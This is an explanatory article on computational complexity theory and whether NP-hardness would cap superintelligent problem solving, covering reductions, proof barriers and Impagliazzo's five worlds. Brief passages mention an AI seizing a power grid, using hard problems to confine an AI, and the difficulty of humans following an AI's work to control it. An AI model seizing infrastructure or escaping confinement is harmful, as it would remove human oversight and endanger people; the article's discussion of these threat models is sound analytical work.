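# Computational complexity as a limit on superintelligent problem solving

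## How complexity theory measures difficulty

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. It grew out of computability theory, in which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can settle certain questions. Complexity theorists study the questions that a procedure can settle, and ask whether any such procedure would finish in a useful amount of time. They have proved that no procedure would for large enough instances of some problems, and they suspect the same of many other problems but have not been able to prove it.

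These results cover every possible method, including methods nobody has thought of, so they come up in debates about superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such a system may well find better methods than ours, but it cannot find one that a theorem rules out. How much that would limit it depends on what the theorems rule out, which is often less than it first appears.

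### Problems, sizes and steps

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions, and an instance is one member of that family. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the problem "Given a whole number, is it prime?" Theorists study chess on an n × n board because chess on the ordinary board is a single finite case that one enormous table could in principle settle. Most of the theory deals with yes-or-no questions. This restriction is less limiting than it seems, because anyone who could quickly answer "Is there a tour of these cities shorter than b miles?" for every b could narrow down the shortest length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths.

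The input size, n, measures how big an instance is, such as the number of digits in an integer, variables in a formula, or people in a network. Counting digits matters because a short numeral can denote a huge number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that a 60-digit binary numeral denotes a number larger than the age of the universe in seconds. Looking for a factor of an n-digit binary number by trying every smaller number therefore takes up to about 2^n divisions. By contrast, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit.

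Running time is a count of basic steps. For each input size n, theorists take the worst case, the instance on which a method needs the most steps, and ask how that maximum grows with n, ignoring constant multiples. A running time is O(n^2), read "order n squared", if there is a constant c such that it stays below c·n^2 for every n past some point. For example, n^3/1000 is not O(n^2), even though it is smaller than n^2 until n reaches 1,000. The complexity of a problem is the growth rate of the best method that exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

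The choice of machine matters little. The usual reference is the Turing machine, an idealised device that reads and writes one square of a tape at a time. An ordinary computer can jump to any memory address in one step, but a Turing machine can imitate it in at most roughly the cube of the original running time. That slowdown is large in practice, but it never turns a polynomial running time (n^2, n^3, or n raised to any fixed power) into an exponential one such as 2^n. Quantum computers may be an exception.

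The difference between those two kinds of growth shows up when hardware improves. Suppose one machine manages 10^12 steps in the time available and its successor, a million times faster, manages 10^18. The largest instances they can finish are:

| Cost of an instance of size n | Slower machine | Faster machine |
|---|---|---|
| n^3 steps | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
| 2^n steps | n = 39 | n = 59 |

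If the number of steps grows as n^3, where n is the size of the problem, a machine a million times faster can solve problems 100 times larger in the same time, because 100^3 is a million. If the number of steps grows as 2^n, the faster machine adds only 20 to the largest n it can handle, because 2^20 is just over a million. Running a million of the slower machines in parallel also adds at most 20, and each further doubling of computing power adds one more.

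If greater intelligence meant only greater speed, exponential running times would greatly limit its benefit. But a better thinker might replace the 2^n method with an n^3 method, and then the second row of the table would no longer apply. Hardness theorems matter to the argument because only they could rule out such a method.

### Easy to check, apparently hard to find

The standard example is 3-SAT. An instance is a list of conditions on variables that can each be true or false. Each condition names three variables, some of them perhaps negated, and demands that at least one of the three come out right. The question is whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions at once. Take three variables and three conditions:

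1. a or b or c
2. not-a or b or not-c
3. a or not-b or not-c

Setting a and b to true and c to false satisfies all three conditions. This is quick to check, since a satisfies the first and third conditions and b satisfies the second. Finding a solution is also easy here because there are only eight possible assignments. Each condition rules out a different one (the first rules out setting all three variables to false), which leaves five solutions.

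With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, but checking whether one of them meets 400 conditions takes at most 1,200 lookups. Each condition rules out one eighth of the assignments. These eighths overlap in complicated ways, and the formula can be satisfied only if they leave at least one assignment uncovered. Nobody knows a method that determines whether they do in polynomial time for every formula. A satisfying assignment is short evidence for a "yes", but nobody knows how to produce comparably short evidence for every "no".

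P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class whose yes answers some method can check in polynomial time, given the right evidence. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", after an imaginary machine that guesses the evidence. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether everything in NP is also in P.

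In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives another example of an NP problem, which is to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Given 300 names, a computer only has to look up 44,850 pairs to check that they are all friends. Without the names, even a network of only a million people contains about 10^1185 groups of 300, and no one knows a method significantly faster than checking them one by one.

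### Translating one problem into another

A reduction is a translation, computable in polynomial time, that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. One such reduction connects finding friends and satisfying formulas, which look like unrelated tasks.

The three-condition formula above translates into a friendship network of nine people, one for each entry in the conditions. Two people are friends if they come from different conditions and their entries do not contradict each other. For example, "a" and "not-a" cannot be friends. Solving the formula then amounts to finding three people who are all friends with each other. Three such people come from three different conditions and their entries do not conflict, so making those entries true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any solution makes at least one entry true in each condition, and choosing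 one true entry from each gives three mutual friends. The same method works for any number of conditions.

Translating 3-SAT into the friendship problem shows that the friendship problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, not the other way around, because a fast method for the friendship problem could then be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in this way. It is NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

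Stephen Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971) showed that satisfiability is NP-complete, and Leonid Levin reached the same result independently in the Soviet Union. It was not obvious that any natural problem could be NP-complete, because such a problem has to encode every other problem in NP, including ones nobody has yet thought to pose.

Every problem in NP has, by definition, a procedure that checks an instance against some proposed evidence within T steps, where T is polynomial in n. The checker's whole run can be written as a table with one row for each step and one column for each square of memory. In T steps the machine can reach at most T squares, so the table has about T^2 cells. True/false variables describe the table for every square, symbol and step, with statements such as "square 7 holds a 1 at step 12" and "the machine is scanning square 7 at step 12".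 Four conditions force the variables to describe a genuine run that accepts: each square holds exactly one symbol at a time, the first row contains the instance, each row follows from the one above by the machine's rules, and the machine accepts at some step.

All of this fits into a formula of polynomial length because computation is local, so what a square holds at one step depends only on what that square and its neighbors held one step earlier. An assignment that satisfies the formula describes the table of an accepting run, with the evidence in its first row. If there is no evidence the checker would accept, the formula has no satisfying assignment.

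Some conditions in the formula will name more than three variables, but these can be split into shorter ones. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or p" together with "not-p or c or d", where p is a new variable. Repeating this leaves a 3-SAT instance.

After that, proving another problem NP-complete required only translating one known NP-complete problem into it. In 1972 Richard Karp presented 21 NP-complete problems, including whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. Fortnow puts the present number in the tens of thousands. A polynomial-time method for any one of them would give polynomial-time methods for them all.

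### Proved and unproved

The class PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, because a machine can try every possible piece of evidence in turn and wipe its memory between attempts. EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in n. It includes PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory has only exponentially many possible states, and it would loop forever if it returned to one. Each class in the sequence P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME therefore contains the one before it.

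Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that the two ends of this sequence differ. Their time hierarchy theorem establishes that a large enough increase in the time allowed always makes more problems solvable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* outlines the proof, which applies here as follows. The problem "does this program, run on this input, accept within 2^n steps?" can be solved in exponential time by running the program. If a polynomial-time method could also solve it, one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses the fast method to find out whether that program accepts its own text within the limit, and does the opposite. When run on its own text, padded with idle instructions so that it finishes within the limit, D would have to accept exactly when it rejects. This is a contradiction, so no polynomial-time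 method can solve the problem.

P and EXPTIME are different, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption. No amount of ingenuity can therefore produce a polynomial-time method for a problem that is complete for EXPTIME, such as Go on an n × n board under some versions of the rules.

Most commonly cited hardness claims are weaker than this. Since P differs from EXPTIME, at least one of the three steps from P through NP and PSPACE to EXPTIME must add problems, but nobody has proved which. Even P = PSPACE has not been ruled out. Calling an NP-complete problem intractable therefore assumes that P ≠ NP. In 1971 Cook offered no lower bound for his problem, said that proving it lies outside P would be a "major breakthrough", and observed that the self-reference argument just described apparently does not carry over. Theorists have since identified further obstacles. The question was still open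 in December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in a post on Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon.

P ≠ NP is widely believed because decades of attempts to find fast methods have failed. Those failures are decent evidence but not proof. The related Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT needs exponentially growing time, is also listed as widely believed in the Encyclopedia's notes, but it was refuted in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports. The new algorithm is still slower than polynomial, so it does not refute P ≠ NP.

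### What a hardness theorem leaves out

If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem exactly in polynomial time. This statement leaves out several things that matter in practice.

The distinction between polynomial and exponential time ignores constant factors and actual input sizes. An algorithm that takes 2^1000·n steps is polynomial but would never finish. One that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps is exponential, yet at n = 1,000,000 it takes two steps, while an n^2 algorithm takes a trillion. Similarly, trying every group of exactly 300 people in the Facebook search takes about n^300 checks, which is polynomial but impractical. (The problem becomes NP-complete when the size of the group is part of the input.) Defenders of the polynomial standard reply that such cases are rare, and that problems known to be in P nearly always have algorithms with exponents below 7. That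 is a fair reply about natural problems in P, but it helps less with algorithms whose better growth rate may bring no practical benefit. For example, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that the new 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the search technique used in today's SAT solvers.

Worst-case analysis also doesn't measure how common hard instances are, because worst-case time is a maximum and a single hard instance of each size is enough to raise it. Satisfiability solvers use heuristics, which often work well but carry no guarantee for every instance, and they routinely handle problems that would look intractable from worst-case analysis alone. But a claim that instances are easy on average depends on which instances will turn up, which is often unknown.

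The theorem also doesn't cover approximate answers. Suppose a city wants to use as few cameras as possible while having one on at least one end of every street. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, but a simple, fast method never uses more than twice that many. For other problems, such as finding the largest group of people who are all friends with each other, even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

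Complexity theory counts the steps needed to solve a problem but doesn't measure how much the answer is worth. A delivery firm whose route is one percent too long burns only about one percent too much fuel, but a codebreaker whose key has one wrong digit may have nothing. The firm can also replace its hard problem with a different one by buying a second van or moving the depot. Fortnow wrote in November 2026 that people are running out of real-world problems for which they would still need P = NP, and asked what it would let anyone do, apart from codebreaking, that they can't already do by other means.

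## The argument that hard problems cap intelligence

Hardness theorems apply to every solver, so several writers have concluded that hard problems limit how far any mind could surpass ours.

### The case for a ceiling

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI laboratory in 2013, makes this argument forcefully in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026). He complains that debates about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical meaning, so nobody can prove theorems about "intelligence" or calculate bounds on it. Hardness, by contrast, has an exact definition and is a property of the problem, regardless of how clever the solver is.

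Adams argues that hard problems would limit a superintelligence much as they limit us. Planning a route, packing a bag with the most valuable items and satisfying a formula are all NP-complete, and pursuing ordinary goals repeatedly involves problems like these. He says people who worry about AI usually assume it would have unlimited skill with information and ask only whether it could act on the physical world, for instance by seizing a power grid. He rejects that assumption. Adams thinks the limit is good news, and suggests that anyone who wants to confine an AI should rely on hard problems, as the designers of encryption do. He concedes that he has no worked-out argument for extending the guarantees of cryptography to AI safety. He demands that people who propose extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of research, base them on something as rigorous as complexity theory.

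The contrast between the two words is less sharp than Adams makes it. Intelligence has at least one mathematical definition, the Legg-Hutter score, which Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*. The score is an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Theorists have proved results about the agent that maximises it, although no computer could run that agent. And the hardness of Adams's examples depends on the assumption that P ≠ NP, as he acknowledges.

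A bigger difficulty is that the dispute is about how much better a superintelligence would be than humans at solving problems. A theorem that limits both equally can't be used to determine the size of that difference.

Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, applied the argument to jobs, and his version has the same flaw. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, he pointed out that NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it once did human calculators. He added that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be difficult or impossible for computers, so people who push at that boundary need not fear running out of work, at least for now. This follows only if people are better than machines at those problems, and the theorems give no reason to think so. His own examples of AI's successes were chess and Go,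 whose generalised versions are at least as hard as the problems he was relying on. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* (2026), by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a model's solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems.

Other writers start from everyday tasks. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* predicts that even superhuman minds will struggle with such NP-hard problems. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, accepts that a superintelligence might have better heuristics than ours for scheduling and planning, but says it could not change the complexity class of those problems. Raye is right about the complexity class, but the concession about heuristics considerably weakens the case for a cap, since better heuristics may be all that a superintelligence needs.

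### The argument in steps

The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote out the steps that such arguments usually leave unstated. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, was mainly answering the technologist Ramez Naam, who had modelled how intelligence might grow if each improvement were harder than the last. Slightly condensed, the premises are:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
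2. Any agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent therefore solves cases only slightly larger than the others can.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

If all five premises are true, an AI that became the best agent in the world would still change little. The last step of the argument is to add up the effects of all AIs and conclude that together they would change little too. Gwern accepts the reasoning as valid but disputes every premise. The argument needs all five, so it fails if any one is false, though its conclusion could still be true for some other reason.

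Whether premises 1 and 2 hold depends on which instances turn up, how good an answer has to be, and whether the solver can swap the task for an easier one, so logic alone can't settle them. For example, a warehouse owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robots don't have to solve a hard vision problem. The answers differ from field to field. In protein folding, Naam's own example, AI has since done far better than the worst-case theory suggested. Simple arithmetic is more useful for assessing premises 3 to 5.

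### How much further the best solver gets

Suppose two solvers can each run 10^12 steps. One solver's method takes 2^n steps on an instance of size n, so it can handle instances up to n = 39. The other's takes 2^(n/10) steps, so it can handle instances up to n = 398, about ten times as large. Both methods are exponential, and both are consistent with P ≠ NP. Premise 2 can therefore be true of both solvers while premise 3 is false. Defending premise 3 would require a lower bound on the exponent that applies to every method. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that 3-SAT has such a bound, but it was refuted in October 2026.

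Gwern also objects that the argument holds computing power fixed, when a capable agent could acquire more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, higher spending and more efficient algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion but add only 33 to the largest n that a method taking 2^n steps could handle, so buying hardware would help little with problems that take exponential time.

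Another argument that minds are roughly equal starts from the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. By analogy, perhaps a patient human could follow anything an AI does. A commenter who studies complexity theory, writing as lazygraduatestudent, suggested this analogy to Gwern and said that an AI might be comprehensible if slowed down by a factor of a million. Gwern replied that people lack the memory, and that such a slowdown is of little use to anyone trying to control the AI. At that rate, retracing one hour of the AI's work would take 114 years.

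### What a small advantage is worth

Gwern tests premise 4 with chess. Magnus Carlsen's rating peaked at about 2882, and in 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, a gap of 476 points. Under the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings, the stronger side's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−476/400)) ≈ 0.94,

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Leaving draws aside, Komodo would win 94 games in 100. To take a five-game match Carlsen would need at least three wins, and the chance of that is

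10 × 0.94² × 0.06³ + 5 × 0.94 × 0.06⁴ + 0.06⁵ ≈ 0.002.

So Komodo would win about 99.8% of matches. Draws wouldn't necessarily help the human, because an average score of 0.94 per game could also come from 88 wins and 12 draws in every 100 games, with no losses for Komodo. The rating gap is only approximate, since chess programs get their ratings mostly by playing one another.

Komodo can't play perfect chess, and the calculation doesn't require it to. Lazygraduatestudent makes the same point about Go. Working out exactly who wins from a random position might be beyond even a quantum computer the size of the galaxy, but an AI doesn't need to do that to beat people at Go.

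Chess is a favorable example for Gwern, though, because a contest rewards whoever is better, even by a small margin. A delivery firm whose routes are already nearly the shortest possible has little to gain from a perfect planner. Gwern replies that one or two percent matters a great deal to a shipping firm whose profit margin is only a few percent. That is true, but largely because the firm has competitors and so is also in a contest. Premise 4 fails for contests and is roughly right for tasks where existing methods already come close to the best possible answer. In those tasks the gain is small because there is little left to improve, not because the problem is hard.

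Premise 5 leaves out how small advantages build up. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) works out a simple case in which an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and so gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. The longest task it can finish at least half the time therefore has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point lets the agent finish a task ten times longer.

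The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that a single mistake ruins the task. Sinha and colleagues then had language models look up the numbers assigned to a series of words and keep a running total, a task that needs no planning. Larger models lasted for many more steps than smaller ones, even where the smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first step. Contrary to the formula's first assumption, accuracy fell as a model's own mistakes accumulated in its context, except in models that reasoned at length before answering. One of these, GPT-5, completed more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

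The steps in that experiment were all easy. Greater reliability lets an agent chain more of them together, but it doesn't help when one step of a plan requires solving a large, hard instance exactly. Compounding therefore counts against premise 5 but not against premise 2.

Gwern also draws on biology, noting that a human has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's roughly 760 million. Gwern thinks each added neuron probably helped less than the one before, yet only humans have remade the planet. The comparison is suggestive, but brain size is only part of the explanation, because people also have language and writing, which let each generation start from what the last one learned. The example is therefore better evidence that gains accumulate than that a bigger brain alone makes a large difference.

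The argument's final step, from one AI to all of them, also has a gap. Training a human Go champion takes years, but anyone with the hardware can copy a Go program at once. Millions of copies of an AI no better than a person at any single task could still transform an economy. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much, and on which problems, large groups of human-level AIs would outperform their individual members.

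Returns to intelligence might have a limit unrelated to complexity classes. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) models discovery as a search through hypotheses by testing them. If reaching the goal takes a certain number of successful tests, and each test takes a fixed time, no agent can finish sooner than the product of the two. Greater intelligence only reduces the number of wasted tests. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a researcher who picks at random runs about ten tests for each success, so perfect judgment would make the work at most ten times faster. This is a real limit wherever experiments are slow and must be run one after another. But the model treats the list of hypotheses and the length of a test as fixed, and a better scientist might improve on either.

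### Better imperfect methods

Aaronson gives the most direct reply to this argument in his survey *P ?= NP* (2017). If P ≠ NP, he writes, the limit applies to every classical computer and plausibly to human brains as well. He points out that machines could defeat humanity without solving arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time. They would only need heuristics that, though imperfect, were better than the imperfect ones evolution gave us. In an earlier blog post, *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, he wrote that the aim in practice is often just to find a better solution than one's competitors. He added that machines that had overtaken us would, like us, still have no general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery.

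This reply shows only that machines could be far ahead of us and still face a ceiling, not that they will be far ahead. When lazygraduatestudent remarked that humans can't do the hard tasks either, Gwern objected that this is equally compatible with everyone being stuck at about the same level. Evidence that much better heuristics exist has to come from particular tasks, and chess and Go provide some.

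A proof that a problem is NP-hard is decent evidence, though far from conclusive, that large instances will cause trouble. Some critics therefore go further than the replies justify. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI*, for example, claims that complexity theory has no practical bearing on what AI can do. Aaronson suspects that heuristics look better than they are because people don't bother with searches they know to be hopeless. His example is looking for a 10-megabyte program that reproduces most of Wikipedia in a reasonable time. Checking a candidate would be easy, so a practical algorithm for NP problems would make the search feasible, but without one hardly anyone would consider it. He also notes that asking for the best solution rather than a good one tends to lead straight to the hard instances.

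Complexity theorists who are impressed by AI still expect it to have limits. Lance Fortnow thinks little apart from codebreaking would still need P = NP. Yet he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that AI will keep improving, "but there are limits".

Genewein and colleagues argue that for a limit to matter in practice, it would have to concern a problem that is hard to solve exactly and also has no good approximate solution. They agree that a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, but consider this nearly irrelevant because very strong play takes far less computation. Theorists know much less about problems that are also hard to approximate, and Genewein and colleagues suspect that often the only way to learn how good an approximation can get is to find one and run it. One of the results Aaronson described in October 2026, a proof of the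 Unique Games Conjecture, partly meets their requirement. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give is NP-hard to find.

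## P versus NP and what each answer would mean

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose yes answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity that it had become the biggest open problem in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, previously held that title but now has a proof.

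### Why most theorists expect P ≠ NP

The share of polled researchers who thought P ≠ NP rose from 61 of 100 in 2002 to 126 of 151 (83%) in 2012, according to the encyclopedia article *P versus NP problem*. Of the others polled in 2002, 9 thought P = NP, 22 were unsure, and 8 suspected that the usual axioms of mathematics can't settle the question.

The main reason to believe that P ≠ NP is still the long failure to find a fast method for any NP-complete problem. Fortnow adds the intuition that a fast method would have to find a needle in a mostly unstructured haystack. He grants that this isn't a proof, and structure can be hard to see. For example, if each condition in a satisfiability formula has two entries instead of three, there are just as many assignments to search, but a fast method exists. The condition "a or b" means that if a is false then b must be true, and a computer can quickly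 follow chains of such implications to check for contradictions. With three entries, making a false still leaves a choice between b and c, and the choices multiply.

### Three barriers to a proof

Proving P ≠ NP requires showing that no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT, including algorithms that look nothing like a search. Theorists have found that three broad kinds of argument cannot do this.

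The oldest barrier is relativization. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers any question of some fixed kind in one step. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay described one oracle that makes P and NP equal for machines that can consult it, and another that makes them differ. The first answers any question in PSPACE, which helps so much that guessing adds nothing. The second may or may not recognize a secret string of n bits, and the problem is to determine whether it does. A machine given the string can confirm it in one query, but a machine without it may have to try nearly all 2^n possibilities. A proof relativizes if it still works when every machine has the same oracle. The self-reference argument that separates P from EXPTIME relativizes because it only runs programs and reverses their answers. As Gasarch (2026) notes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*,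 relativizing techniques can't settle P versus NP, since they would have to give the same answer with both oracles.

The natural proofs barrier concerns circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. One way to prove P ≠ NP would be to find a property that 3-SAT has and that no function with a small circuit has. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in the 1990s that the properties theorists had used for similar results were common among random functions and fairly quick to test for. A test like that would break codes that rely on functions small circuits can compute but no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones, because random functions often have the property and these functions never do. So if strong enough encryption exists, no argument of this type can show that 3-SAT needs large circuits.

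Algebrization extends the first barrier. Around 1990 theorists found a technique that does not relativize. They turned logical formulas into polynomials, writing "a and b" as a·b and "not a" as 1 − a, then evaluated them at numbers other than 0 and 1, which can reveal facts about a formula that no single true/false assignment does. In 2008 Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that this technique is not enough to settle P versus NP either. They let machines consult both an oracle and a polynomial that extends the oracle's answers to other numbers. The known results from the technique still hold in that setting, but P and NP are equal with some of these oracles and different with others.

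These barriers do not make a proof impossible, and a related problem has recently been solved. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-generated proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Both have n! terms for an n × n grid, but a shortcut computes the determinant in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that Anthropic's proof rules out such a shortcut for the permanent using only addition and multiplication. The number of operations must be at least n raised to the power c·(log n)^(1/3), for some positive constant c. This eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the exponent grows very slowly, doubling only when n has eight times as many digits.

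The result does not imply P ≠ NP, because an ordinary computer can also inspect the individual digits of a number. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, still thinks that both proofs should avoid the natural proofs barrier, since they end with a self-reference argument. He had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, and he then raised it to 96%. A day later he wrote that, for the first time, he felt a proof was "not far" (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*).

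Fortnow does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". He thinks nobody has a workable approach, and he wrote in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) that none of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October brought one closer. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public website where 117 AI agents had produced 457 computer-checked intermediate results after about twenty hours, but Maier sees no sign that they are nearer to settling P versus NP.

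One reader of Fortnow's blog argued that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, so Fortnow would have to be confident that people would not have found a proof in centuries. Another objected to his point that a proof must rule out infinitely many algorithms, since Turing's short proof that no program can determine whether any given program halts does the same. A third replied that it is much easier to show that no algorithm ever works than to show that none works in polynomial time.

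Fortnow's claim that P versus NP needs new ideas is stronger than his claim about when they will arrive, which his recent forecasts also give some reason to doubt. In June 2026 he complained on the blog Computational Complexity that he couldn't get an AI to write a full proof of even a trivial fact about P in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Five months later Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with a Lean version.

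### What each answer would give a superintelligence

If P = NP and the algorithm is fast in practice, anyone could use it to find solutions, even though it only answers yes-or-no questions. They would ask whether a formula has a solution in which the first variable is true, fix that variable according to the answer, and repeat with the next one. A formula with 100 variables takes about 100 questions.

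*A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) describes what would follow if P = NP. Chip designers would get the best possible layouts. Mathematicians would get a proof of any theorem in time roughly proportional to the proof's length. A computer could learn a task from an expert's examples by finding the simplest program that matches them. It could also break any code. The lecture notes *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explain that this is because reversing a function f means finding an x for which f(x) equals the known output, and checking a proposed x takes only one run of f.

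A practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would add more to what a superintelligence could do than any other outcome, but it might shrink the superintelligence's lead over everyone else. Anyone with a copy of the algorithm could run the same searches, and cleverness would matter mainly in choosing what to search for. Fortnow would welcome such an algorithm because it could help cure diseases without the fear of AI systems turning on us. His co-blogger William Gasarch doubts that civilisation would come through the period of broken encryption well.

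P = NP could also be true with an algorithm too slow to be useful. If it took n^100 steps, a formula with ten variables would need 10^100 steps, whereas trying every assignment means checking only 1,024. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that a proof of P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. A superintelligence would gain nothing immediately from such a slow algorithm, though it might improve it. The first proven polynomial-time test for prime numbers, from 2002, took roughly n^12 steps for an n-digit number, and within a few years mathematicians had reduced this to about n^6.

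A proof might show that a fast algorithm exists without identifying one. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour did this for some problems about networks. They proved that each can be solved by checking for a finite list of forbidden patterns, which takes polynomial time, but their theory gives no general way to find the list.

If P = NP, however, a suitable algorithm is already known. Levin described this algorithm, called universal search, in 1973. It runs every possible program at once, giving each program of L bits a share of 1/4^L of the running time. (There are 2^L programs of that length, so the shares add up to one.) Whenever a program outputs a proposed solution, universal search checks it, stopping at the first one that works. If some program of L bits finds a solution in T steps, universal search finds one in about 4^L·T steps, plus the time for checking. The factor 4^L is the same for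 every instance, so if P = NP, universal search already solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time, although nobody can prove that it does.

Universal search is useless in practice. If the fast program is 1,000 bits long, about as long as this sentence, the search is slower by a factor of roughly 10^602. It also runs forever on a formula that has no solution. But a superintelligence would not have to try programs in order of length. It could start with promising ones and test them on difficult formulas, since solutions are easy to check. A proof that a fast program exists would give it more reason to search this way, but would not guarantee success.

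If P ≠ NP, the worst-case limit on NP-hard problems applies to every mind, but it may be mild at practical sizes. For example, a method that takes n^(log₂ log₂ n) steps is not polynomial, but its exponent is only about 4.3 for a million variables. It may also be impossible to prove either answer from the usual axioms, no matter how intelligent the prover is.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

P ≠ NP is a statement about worst cases, but codebreakers and planners usually face typical ones. Russell Impagliazzo therefore described five worlds that differ in how hard NP problems are on average, meaning over random instances from any source that a computer can sample efficiently.

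| World | What is true there | Are typical instances easy? | Does encryption survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or fast randomised methods do the same job | Yes, and so are the hardest | No |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average | Yes | No |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Not for some problems | No |
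| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Not for some problems | Only between people who already share a secret |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Not for some problems | Yes, even between strangers |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Public-key encryption lets two people who have never met agree on a secret while others listen.

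Impagliazzo explains the differences with a story about a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to set the young Carl Friedrich Gauss a problem that Gauss can't solve but Grouse can. In Algorithmica, Grouse can't find one. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but Grouse might need a week to find one that takes Gauss a day. That makes codes impractical, because their users would have to work about as hard as the people trying to break them.

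Heuristica seems almost as good as Algorithmica for a problem solver, but solving times can compound. Suppose each problem takes twice as long to solve as it took to think up, and each solution suggests the next problem, so all the time spent so far counts as time spent thinking up the next one. Each round then triples the total time. If the first problem took an hour to think up, solving ten in a row would take 59,049 hours, or nearly seven years. A superintelligence whose research builds on its own results could face this growth even if every problem were "easy on average".

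In Pessiland, Grouse can easily produce problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. If he used random bits to generate a problem together with its answer, Gauss could work backward from the problem to those bits and find the answer, because Pessiland has no one-way functions. In Minicrypt, Grouse can pick a number x, compute y = f(x) with a one-way function f, and ask Gauss for an input that gives y. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favorite pupil can talk openly in front of Gauss and still agree on a problem that only the two of them can solve. Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was closest to our world because, as far as anyone knew, RSA encryption was secure, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best".

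P ≠ NP is true in each of the last four worlds, so a proof of it would not show which of them we live in. A method can be fast on average but very slow in the worst case. Suppose it takes n steps on every instance of size n except for one in 2^n, on which it takes 2^n steps. Its average is about n + 1 steps. At n = 100, that is about 101 steps, while the worst case takes about 10^30. Ruling out Heuristica would require a proof that typical instances are hard for every method, and nobody knows how to derive that from P ≠ NP.

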